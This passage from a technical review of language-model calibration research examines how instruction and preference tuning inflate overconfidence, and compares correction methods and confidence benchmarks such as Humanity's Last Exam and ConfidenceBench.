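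Preference tuning could raise confidence even with unlimited data. Suppose that on some type of question, the first of two possible answers is right 60% of the time. Pretraining would lead a model to split its probability 60% to 40%. Now suppose training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that picks the first answer with probability p earns 0.4 + 0.2p on average, which is highest when p is 100%. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the best probability is then proportional to

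original probability × exp(expected reward ÷ penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the model's probability for the first answer rises from 60% to about 92%, but that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, list two related explanations from earlier work. The reward models used in RLHF tend to score confident responses higher whether or not they are right, and optimising for people's preferences can lead a model to ignore alternatives that may be correct.

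### Six base models and their chat versions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested six base models and their chat versions on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They measured confidence using the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters. They tested each chat model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The table shows ECE in points, with accuracy in brackets.

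| Model | Base | Chat, plain prompt | Chat, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 (62.8%) | 11.8 (68.8%) | 16.7 (69.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 (74.0%) | 8.0 (78.6%) | 10.9 (79.3%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 (67.7%) | 24.0 (69.8%) | 24.2 (73.0%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 (81.4%) | 11.3 (82.1%) | 13.7 (83.2%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 (49.5%) | 38.4 (57.0%) | 42.1 (58.1%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 (73.0%) | 22.3 (74.4%) | 24.5 (74.5%) |
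| Average | 6.2 (68.1%) | 19.3 (71.8%) | 22.0 (72.9%) |

The paper reports that, on average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, and the template raised ECE by another 2.74 points. The paper writes these changes as percentages, but they are differences in percentage points. Tuning tripled the calibration error.

In some models, confidence must have risen far more than accuracy between the base and chat versions. The base Gemma 3 4B had a mean confidence of at most 55.7%, which is its accuracy plus its ECE. The chat version seems to have been almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, but only 58% were right. Its Brier score of 0.416 supports this, since a completely certain model with that accuracy would score 0.419 on its chosen answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, but complete certainty would then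 give only 0.209, so the reported Brier scores appear to cover only the chosen answer.

The test may also have been small, since almost all the accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 285, which would be five questions per subject. With 285 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time could have an ECE of up to about 7 points by chance. The base models' calibration errors could therefore be mostly noise, as could Llama 70B's rise from 5.7 to 8.0. The increases for Qwen3 4B and both Gemmas are much too large to be noise. The template raised ECE in all six models, which is unlikely to be chance, but its average accuracy gain would be only about three questions.

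The comparison doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning. The paper describes the chat models as instruction-tuned, but developers usually apply preference tuning too before they release a chat model.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

To find out why the template matters, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. They then asked the model whether the answer was correct and used its probability of "true" as the confidence. They did this for each of the four options, so the answers in the model's turn weren't necessarily ones it would have chosen.

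Across the six chat models, confidence was on average 15.8 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, and ECE was 9.8 points higher. Total confidence in the four options, which should be 100%, was much higher than that in both cases, and higher still for answers in the model's turn. The increase in confidence also appeared in GPT-5.2 (7.6 points) and on GSM8K maths problems (19.5 points on average for the six models), and it persisted when the researchers asked for confidence in words or percentages.

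Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. Part of the effect may come from the wording, though, because the version that asks for a percentage refers to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The improvement also isn't uniform. Qwen3 4B became 16.4 points less confident with the change, but its ECE fell by only 0.2.

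### Does every task become a shift after tuning?

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, propose treating the tuning data as the familiar distribution and every later task as a shift. They rely on a theorem from research on models that combine images and text, which limits the error on shifted data:

error on shifted data ≤ error on familiar data + d/σ + other terms

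Here d is the number of features and σ measures how diverse they are. For two normalised features, d/σ is 2 if they are uncorrelated (σ = 1) and 20 if their correlation is 0.9 (σ = 0.1). Fine-tuning can make features less diverse, which raises the upper bound on the error.

However, a higher limit doesn't mean a higher error. For normalised features, σ is at most 1, so d/σ is at least the number of features, which is in the thousands for a language model. The error is a squared distance between two sets of probabilities, so it can't exceed 2. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for these models, and contributes to the argument only by suggesting that feature diversity matters.

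Huang and colleagues tuned three base models on three instruction datasets and tested them on MMLU. They then repeated the tuning with label smoothing on every token of the answers. The table shows ECE without and with smoothing.

| Tuning data | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4 → 9.4 | 11.3 → 7.3 | 34.3 → 12.5 |
| Tulu 3 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 34.1 → 2.0 |
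| OpenHermes | 7.1 → 1.4 | 3.8 → 1.6 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in every case and reduced MMLU accuracy by at most 0.8 points. It also lowered ECE on HellaSWAG and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Llama and Mistral were worst calibrated when tuned on Alpaca and best when tuned on OpenHermes, while Gemma was badly calibrated with all three tuning datasets.

These tests don't show that shift causes the tuned models' overconfidence, because none of them uses text like the tuning data. If the models were just as overconfident on such text, the problem would be general overconfidence. MMLU may even be closer to the pretraining data than Alpaca is, since the web has plenty of exam questions. Without a test on familiar data, we also can't tell whether label smoothing, the proposed repair, worsens calibration there, as it did for RoBERTa.

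Huang and colleagues also noticed that smoothing helped less in smaller Llama models, and they suggest that a small model with a large vocabulary can't become very confident in the first place. In their analysis, the highest confidence a model can reach is

1 ÷ (1 + (vocabulary size − 1) × exp(−g))

where g is the largest possible gap between the top score and the others. It grows with the square root of the number of features. To reach 99% confidence, a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary needs a gap of 15.0, and one with 128,000 tokens needs 16.4. Vocabulary size therefore makes only a modest difference.

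Gemma 2 2B is hard to fit into this explanation. It has few features and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, yet it was the most overconfident model Huang and colleagues tuned. They attribute this to a cap on Gemma's scores. But by their formula, a cap makes the gap smaller, which should make high confidence harder to reach.

### Languages missing from the tuning data

Languages offer a clearer test of unfamiliar material, because most instruction datasets are mainly in a few widely used languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested similar models on translated versions of MMLU in 42 languages. Each language has about 14,000 questions, so chance adds only about a point to ECE. They conclude that tuned models are less calibrated than base models in all the languages. They report that in languages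 missing from the tuning data, such as Yoruba, tuning raises confidence but improves accuracy little or not at all.

Their results for individual languages are less uniform. The table shows ECE before and after tuning on OpenHermes, with accuracy in brackets.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 → 7.4 (60.3% → 62.7%) | 2.2 → 7.1 (57.6% → 59.0%) | 3.2 → 31.1 (46.1% → 52.9%) |
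| German | 2.2 → 9.0 (51.5% → 51.8%) | 2.2 → 5.2 (44.5% → 49.0%) | 4.4 → 30.9 (36.7% → 44.1%) |
| Arabic | 2.5 → 8.4 (45.3% → 45.9%) | 6.0 → 4.3 (30.5% → 32.6%) | 5.5 → 35.4 (32.9% → 37.6%) |
| Bengali | 2.7 → 8.6 (37.5% → 37.9%) | 7.0 → 4.2 (27.7% → 29.1%) | 6.9 → 37.3 (30.1% → 33.2%) |
| Amharic | 5.5 → 6.4 (29.2% → 29.7%) | 7.2 → 7.2 (25.6% → 27.3%) | 7.1 → 18.7 (26.8% → 28.1%) |

Gemma fits the claim about accuracy best. Tuning raised its accuracy by about 7 points in English and German but only 1.3 in Amharic, which is unlikely to be in the tuning data. Its ECE rose in all five languages, but less in Amharic than in English. Llama's ECE rose by about the same amount in Bengali as in English, and Mistral became better calibrated in Arabic and Bengali after tuning. Tuning therefore does not consistently harm calibration most in languages outside the tuning data.

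Label smoothing on the tuning data also helped in other languages. After tuning on OpenHermes, it cut Gemma's average ECE across the 42 languages from 31.7 points to 4.4, slightly below the base model's 5.1. It helped less after tuning on Alpaca, lowering the average from 24.2 to 17.0 for Gemma and from 16.2 to 13.1 for Llama. In Amharic, Mistral's ECE after Alpaca rose from 14.4 points without smoothing to 20.4 with it, and to 32.1 with twice as much smoothing. Testing only in English would have missed this, because smoothing improved Mistral's calibration there.

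### Where the gap is small

MMLU-ProX, a second multilingual test in the same study, is harder and has up to ten options per question. On this test, the base versions of Mistral and Llama had average ECEs of 15.0 and 14.3 points. Tuning on OpenHermes or Tulu 3 lowered Mistral's to about 13 and raised Llama's to about 16. So base models aren't well calibrated on every difficult test, and where they are poorly calibrated, tuning may change little.

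Some chat models are also fairly well calibrated. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four preference-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They chose models that were badly calibrated, but Vicuna-7B, which they describe as an RLHF model, had an ECE of only 5.8 points, compared with 33.5 for Mistral-7B, which was tuned with DPO. A user therefore can't infer how overconfident a model is just from knowing that it has had preference tuning.

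### Which stage does the damage?

OLMo 2 is an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage, so the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning can be measured separately. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA. ECE was 16.3 points after instruction tuning, 19.6 after preference tuning with DPO, and 21.2 after a third stage that rewards the model for answers an automatic checker can verify.

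The base model's ECE on its own answers appears only in a plot, but its confidence in the final chat model's answers had an ECE of 2.7. If its confidence in its own answers was similarly accurate, instruction tuning accounts for about three-quarters of the total rise in ECE. Preference tuning also increased the error, but by less. These results cover one model on one set of questions.

Tan and colleagues measure confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, which also affects these figures. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 40%, 95% and 99%, the average is 78%, although the model gives the whole answer a probability of only about 38%. Once a model has written the first part of a name, the rest is often easy to predict, so the average can be high even when the model gave that name a low probability.

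Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling several answers and using the share that agree as the measure of confidence, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. Measured this way, the DPO-trained OLMo 2 model they tested had an ECE of 7.2 points on TriviaQA. The two studies may not have used the same checkpoint or prompts, but the difference is large enough to suggest that some of the overconfidence reported for chat models comes from averaging token probabilities.

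### Using the base model to correct the chat model

If tuning is what damages calibration, the base model might supply a better confidence for the chat model's answers. Tan and colleagues tested this in two ways. The first takes three steps:

1. The chat model answers a question.
2. The base model reads the question and the answer, and computes the probability it would have given to each token of the answer.
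3. The average of these probabilities becomes the confidence.

This requires running a second model on every answer. The other version trains one matrix and a list of offsets to convert the chat model's final features into the base model's, then feeds the converted features to the base model's last layer. Training requires questions but not their answers. The table shows ECE for Llama 3.1 8B alongside results for temperature scaling, which does require the answers.

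| Questions | Chat model | Temperature scaling | Base model's confidence | Converted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Natural Questions | 45.3 | 4.6 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| WebQuestions | 38.3 | 9.3 | 18.7 | 20.9 |
| SQuAD | 52.6 | 9.1 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| MMLU | 10.7 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

The linearly converted features do almost as well as the base model itself, so tuning doesn't seem to erase the information behind the base model's confidence. But the base model's confidence is also poorly calibrated on Natural Questions and SQuAD, so only part of the chat model's error there can come from tuning. Larger models did better on TriviaQA, where ECE for the Qwen2.5 chat models fell from 34.1 points with 7 billion parameters to 20.9 with 72 billion. Using the base model's confidence lowered these to 11.2 and 4.4.

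Tan and colleagues also tested whether the corrections transfer between the first four sets of questions in the table. On average, the converted features had almost exactly the same ECE on a new set as on the set used to train them, while temperature scaling was 8.9 points worse. They conclude that the converted features generalise better, and the features' error is certainly more stable. But temperature scaling would still have a lower ECE on new questions, about 15 points compared with about 20, because it started from an average of about 6 on these four sets. The converted features make most sense for an engineer who has no labelled answers at all.

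### Changing the training to survive a shift

Jin and colleagues argue that no single temperature can suit every dataset, and their method, CALM, changes the model's weights instead. Its inner goal is the usual one of predicting the right tokens in the training data. Its outer goal is to spread out the model's probabilities on held-out inputs as much as possible by adjusting a separate scale and shift for every token in the vocabulary. The inner goal limits this spreading, because a model that spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens would be useless.

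They fitted CALM on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and tested the models on the 3,000 multiple-choice questions, which come from MMLU, two science question sets and a medical one. The table shows ECE in points, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 17.8 (66.8%) | 25.1 | 10.5 (64.5%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 (44.7%) | 9.5 | 3.8 (45.0%) |
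| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 (59.7%) | 6.1 | 8.8 (59.0%) |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 (59.8%) | 27.4 | 8.2 (51.6%) |

Temperature scaling worsened calibration in two of the four models, so a temperature fitted on general instructions can work poorly on exam questions. CALM improved calibration in all four, but Mistral lost 8 points of accuracy. Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy above 80% of its original level, which allows losses of that size. In repeated runs, the results for Vicuna and OLMo 2 were stable, while those for Llama and Mistral varied much more.

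The order reversed when the researchers fitted the corrections on questions like the test questions. Temperature scaling had the lower ECE on all four models, between 2.2 and 5.9 points, while CALM's ranged from 3.8 to 25.3. An engineer who has labelled examples of the task can therefore do better with temperature scaling, which fits one number, than with CALM, which requires retraining and is more useful when the task is unknown.

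In another transfer test, this time with written answers, the models trained on PopQA and were tested on TriviaQA. CALM lowered the average ECE from 8.5 points to 6.7, with most of the gain in Mistral and Vicuna and none in OLMo 2. Label smoothing, which had worked well during instruction tuning, failed badly here, with an ECE of 30.5 points for OLMo 2 and 100 for Vicuna. An ECE of 100 means that for every question, all of Vicuna's sampled answers agreed and all were wrong, so smoothing had destroyed the model's ability to answer as well as its calibration.

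## How far do these results extend to current chat and reasoning models?

Vicuna and OLMo 2 are open models, so researchers can run them and read the probability of every token. The chat models that most people use run on their developers' servers, and many developers don't reveal those probabilities. Chat models also write free text, in which the same answer can take many forms, whereas a classifier picks from a fixed list of labels.

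Token probabilities are also hard to use with reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens in a reasoning model and got an ECE of 36 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Even if every developer published these probabilities, they would be a poor guide to whether a reasoning model's answer is correct.

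### Stated confidence and answer agreement

One substitute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "80%", along with its answer. This takes a single response and works with any model. But the model generates the number as text, based on whatever training taught it about writing such numbers, so the number may have little to do with how often the answer would be right.

The other substitute is agreement among repeated answers, which both Nakkiran and colleagues and Jin and colleagues used. Ten answers take ten times the computation of one, and someone has to decide which of them mean the same thing. The method also fails when a model repeats the same mistake every time, as Vicuna did after label smoothing.

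A model can do badly on one measure and well on the other. Asked the same question three times, it might name three different rivers and give 90% confidence each time. Damani and colleagues checked for this by adding up a model's average confidence in each distinct answer it gave to a question. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%, but on unfamiliar datasets it often did.

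The right confidence also depends on whether a model is asked before or after it reasons. *CALIBER* distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which estimates how likely its answer is to be right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence beforehand should be 60%. Afterwards, it should ideally be close to 100% for the six right answers and close to zero for the other four.

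### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of stated confidence on unfamiliar questions comes from Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*. It has 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 specialists, on subjects from Biblical Hebrew to the tendons of hummingbirds. Contributors had to write questions that an internet search wouldn't easily answer, and human reviewers saw only those that had defeated several leading models. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The calibration error is a relative of ECE that squares the gaps:

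calibration error = √(sum over bins of (predictions in the bin ÷ all predictions) × (accuracy − mean confidence)²)

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this figure is never lower than the ECE for the same bins, and the two aren't interchangeable.

The eight models in the original paper were between 2.7% and 13.4% accurate, with calibration errors of 73 to 89 points. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is low partly by design. As with SimpleQA, choosing questions that models get wrong exaggerates their overconfidence.

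Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, has continued to run newer models on it. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard showed calibration errors as low as 20 points in autumn 2026. A model's calibration error can fall because its accuracy rises, even if its confidence never changes. For example, a model that gave 90% confidence to every question would have a calibration error of 90 minus its accuracy. To show whether newer models are better calibrated or only more accurate, the table compares this imaginary model with GPT-4o, from the original paper, and with newer models that the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* and an earlier version of it list with Scale's figures.

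| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if confidence were always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 87 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 54 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 44 |

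Higher accuracy alone would produce most of the improvement since GPT-4o. The Claude and GPT models do 7 to 10 points better than the imaginary model, which suggests that their confidence is somewhat lower or varies more sensibly between questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview does 7 points worse, even though it is the most accurate model in the table.

On the full leaderboard, though, models with similar accuracy can have very different calibration errors. Five models that were 19% to 22% accurate had errors from 34 to 72. The model with an error of 20 was 46.5% accurate, so its mean confidence was at most 66.5%. Its confidence really did differ from that of Gemini, which was equally accurate. Scale lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest models, at 46.1% accuracy but gives no calibration figure for it.

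Mistakes in the answer key also inflate these errors. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's creators partly replicated this. A model that confidently gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key counts as overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) compares eight frontier models on the original and corrected questions. Flaws in the written explanations don't affect the measured errors, because the usual grading uses only the final answer.

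Phan and colleagues treat high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, by which they mean confidently making up answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model can have either one without the other. A model that always makes up its answers and gives them 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right but gives 0% confidence has an error of 100.

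### An independent test of 15 models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, so the models can't have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions require picturing physical situations, and a quarter are exacting calculations. Another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times.

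The main measure is the Brier score of the chosen answer. Guessing at 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 0.367, as bad as a model that is always certain but right 63% of the time. Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing.

One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models, despite lower accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 82.7% accurate and would have scored 0.143 if it had given that confidence to every question, so varying its confidence improved its score modestly. The volunteer was 70.5% accurate (the four category scores average 66%, so one of these figures may be wrong) and would have scored 0.208 with constant confidence, about twice the actual score. The volunteer was therefore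 much better than Gemini at telling right answers from wrong ones, although one person is a weak baseline.

The same models were calibrated very differently on the two tests. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of ConfidenceBench, but its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was 46 points, almost certainly because of overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score on ConfidenceBench but had an error of 51 points on Humanity's Last Exam. As with classifiers, good calibration on one kind of question did not guarantee good calibration on much harder ones.

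On the questions meant to be unknowable, the strongest models gave about 25% confidence but were right far more often than one time in four, so some of the answers must have been guessable from context. Most of the refusals, which count as guesses at 25%, came from models that declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books.

### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

*ConfidenceBench* tests the same GPT-5 model at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The score improved from low to standard effort but did not clearly differ between standard and high. Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, the improvement may not be a gain in calibration.

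*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than other chat models, and that their calibration improved as the chain of thought went on. Qwen3, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought, was significantly better calibrated with one. Ordinary chat models also became better calibrated on both datasets tested when the prompt contained three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning. The benefit therefore seems to come from the reasoning itself and not only from how developers train reasoning models.

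Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found instead that longer reasoning made models more overconfident, and that accuracy peaked at 48.7%. But the models had to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, not how likely their own answers were to be right. A long argument for a statement may make it look better established than experts consider it. Letting the models search for evidence raised accuracy to 89.3%, though the searches may have turned up the experts' own ratings.

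Early results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that reasoning can raise accuracy without lowering confidence much. Accuracy plus calibration error, a rough estimate of average confidence, is between 88 and 94 for seven of the eight models in the original paper, including the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The exception is DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, at 81.5.

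### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this encourages guessing. A confident wrong answer also costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani and colleagues changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, and stating 90% earns only 0.27.

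A model that states the true probability p earns p² on average, so the reward still favours the answer most likely to be right. Not every calibration reward does this. If the penalty were the negative log-likelihood, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn zero.

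They trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA and tested it on six other datasets, including trivia, maths and graduate-level science. They repeated the experiment by training on maths and testing on five other datasets. The table shows ECE in points, with accuracy in brackets. The classifier is a second model trained to predict whether the ordinary reasoning model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA | Six unseen datasets | Maths | Five unseen datasets |
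|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53 (39.7%) | 40 (53.3%) | 39 (56.1%) | 45 (47.8%) |
| Ordinary reward | 37 (63.0%) | 46 (53.9%) | 26 (72.9%) | 49 (52.5%) |
| Ordinary reward plus classifier | 7 (63.0%) | 24 (53.9%) | 10 (72.9%) | 33 (52.5%) |
| Calibration reward | 3 (62.1%) | 21 (56.2%) | 10 (72.7%) | 25 (50.9%) |

After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model's ECE equals its error rate, both on HotpotQA (37%) and on the unseen datasets (46%). A model that is about 100% confident in every answer would produce this result. Ordinary training therefore reduced ECE on HotpotQA only by raising accuracy. On the unseen datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE got worse.

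Damani and colleagues found errors in the base model's stated confidence, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues, who found base models fairly well calibrated, measured agreement among answers. Pretraining seems to give a model answers that vary about as much as they should, without teaching it to state its confidence accurately.

The calibration reward gave the lowest ECE on unseen data among the methods in the table, but its errors of 21 and 25 points are still large. After training on HotpotQA, the model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time on familiar data and 68% on unseen data. This ranking ability barely changed, while ECE rose sevenfold. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern in the estimates they trained on trivia.

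The new training also prompted the model to write an analysis of its own uncertainty. Without that analysis, ECE on the unseen datasets rose from 21 to 26. Prompting the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE from 46 to 39, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Why the reward doesn't fully work

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, investigated why large errors remain. Before any calibration training, three recent models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they gave high confidence to wrong answers too. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on the responses it produces, so a model that writes "95%" in 99 responses out of 100 gets almost no feedback about lower values. Wang and colleagues prove that how often a model produces a confidence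 value limits the training signal for that value.

Qwen3-8B, trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, was tested on two sets of maths problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model showed the same pattern as classifiers under severe shift, even though it was trained specifically to report its confidence accurately.

Their remedy is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The original model attempts each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and its own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). For a question that the model solves 30% of the time, right answers get 65% and wrong ones 15%, so the average target is still 30%. Training uses equal numbers of examples at each target value, so the model learns to express low confidence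 as well as high. It learns the reasoning only from responses with right answers.

Across 16 sets of maths and general reasoning questions, this step lowered calibration error for all five reward methods tested, with about the same accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead trains on the confidence that the model states both during its reasoning and at the end. These methods are new, and the published tests mostly use models with around 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

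### Pretraining, size and ensembling in chat models

No one has directly tested whether pretraining protects calibration in chat models, because there is no comparable chat model without pretraining. The closest evidence is indirect, from Tan and colleagues, who found that a base model's probabilities often gave better confidence estimates for a chat model's answers than the chat model's own probabilities did. This suggests that pretraining supplies useful information about uncertainty, which later training can obscure. It doesn't show that more pretraining, or more varied pretraining, would improve a chat model's calibration on unfamiliar questions.

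Some studies directly test the effect of size, but differences in accuracy complicate all of them. From 7 to 72 billion parameters, the larger Qwen2.5 chat models had lower ECE on trivia, but they were presumably also more accurate. In *ConfidenceBench*, the larger model of each generation always had the lower Brier score, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues take as evidence that scale improves calibration. But the Brier score also improves with accuracy, companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, and a large and a small model from the same company may differ in training as well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, so newer models weren't always better. A clean test would compare chat models of several sizes with the same training and measure the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

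The closest test of ensembling is an experiment by Damani and colleagues, whose model wrote several separate analyses of its uncertainty for each answer. Averaging the resulting confidences improved the Brier score only modestly. The gain was small because averaging many estimates for a fixed answer lowers the Brier score by the variance of those estimates, so estimates with a standard deviation of 10 points improve it by at most 0.01. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the estimates share. If every estimate is 20 points too high, the average is too.

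Asking one model the same question repeatedly can lower confidence more, because its answers may differ. But those answers all come from the same weights, unlike the predictions of a deep ensemble. None of these studies averages separately trained chat models and measures calibration on unfamiliar questions. Humanity's Last Exam would suit such a test, since its questions are public and several companies' models have already answered them.
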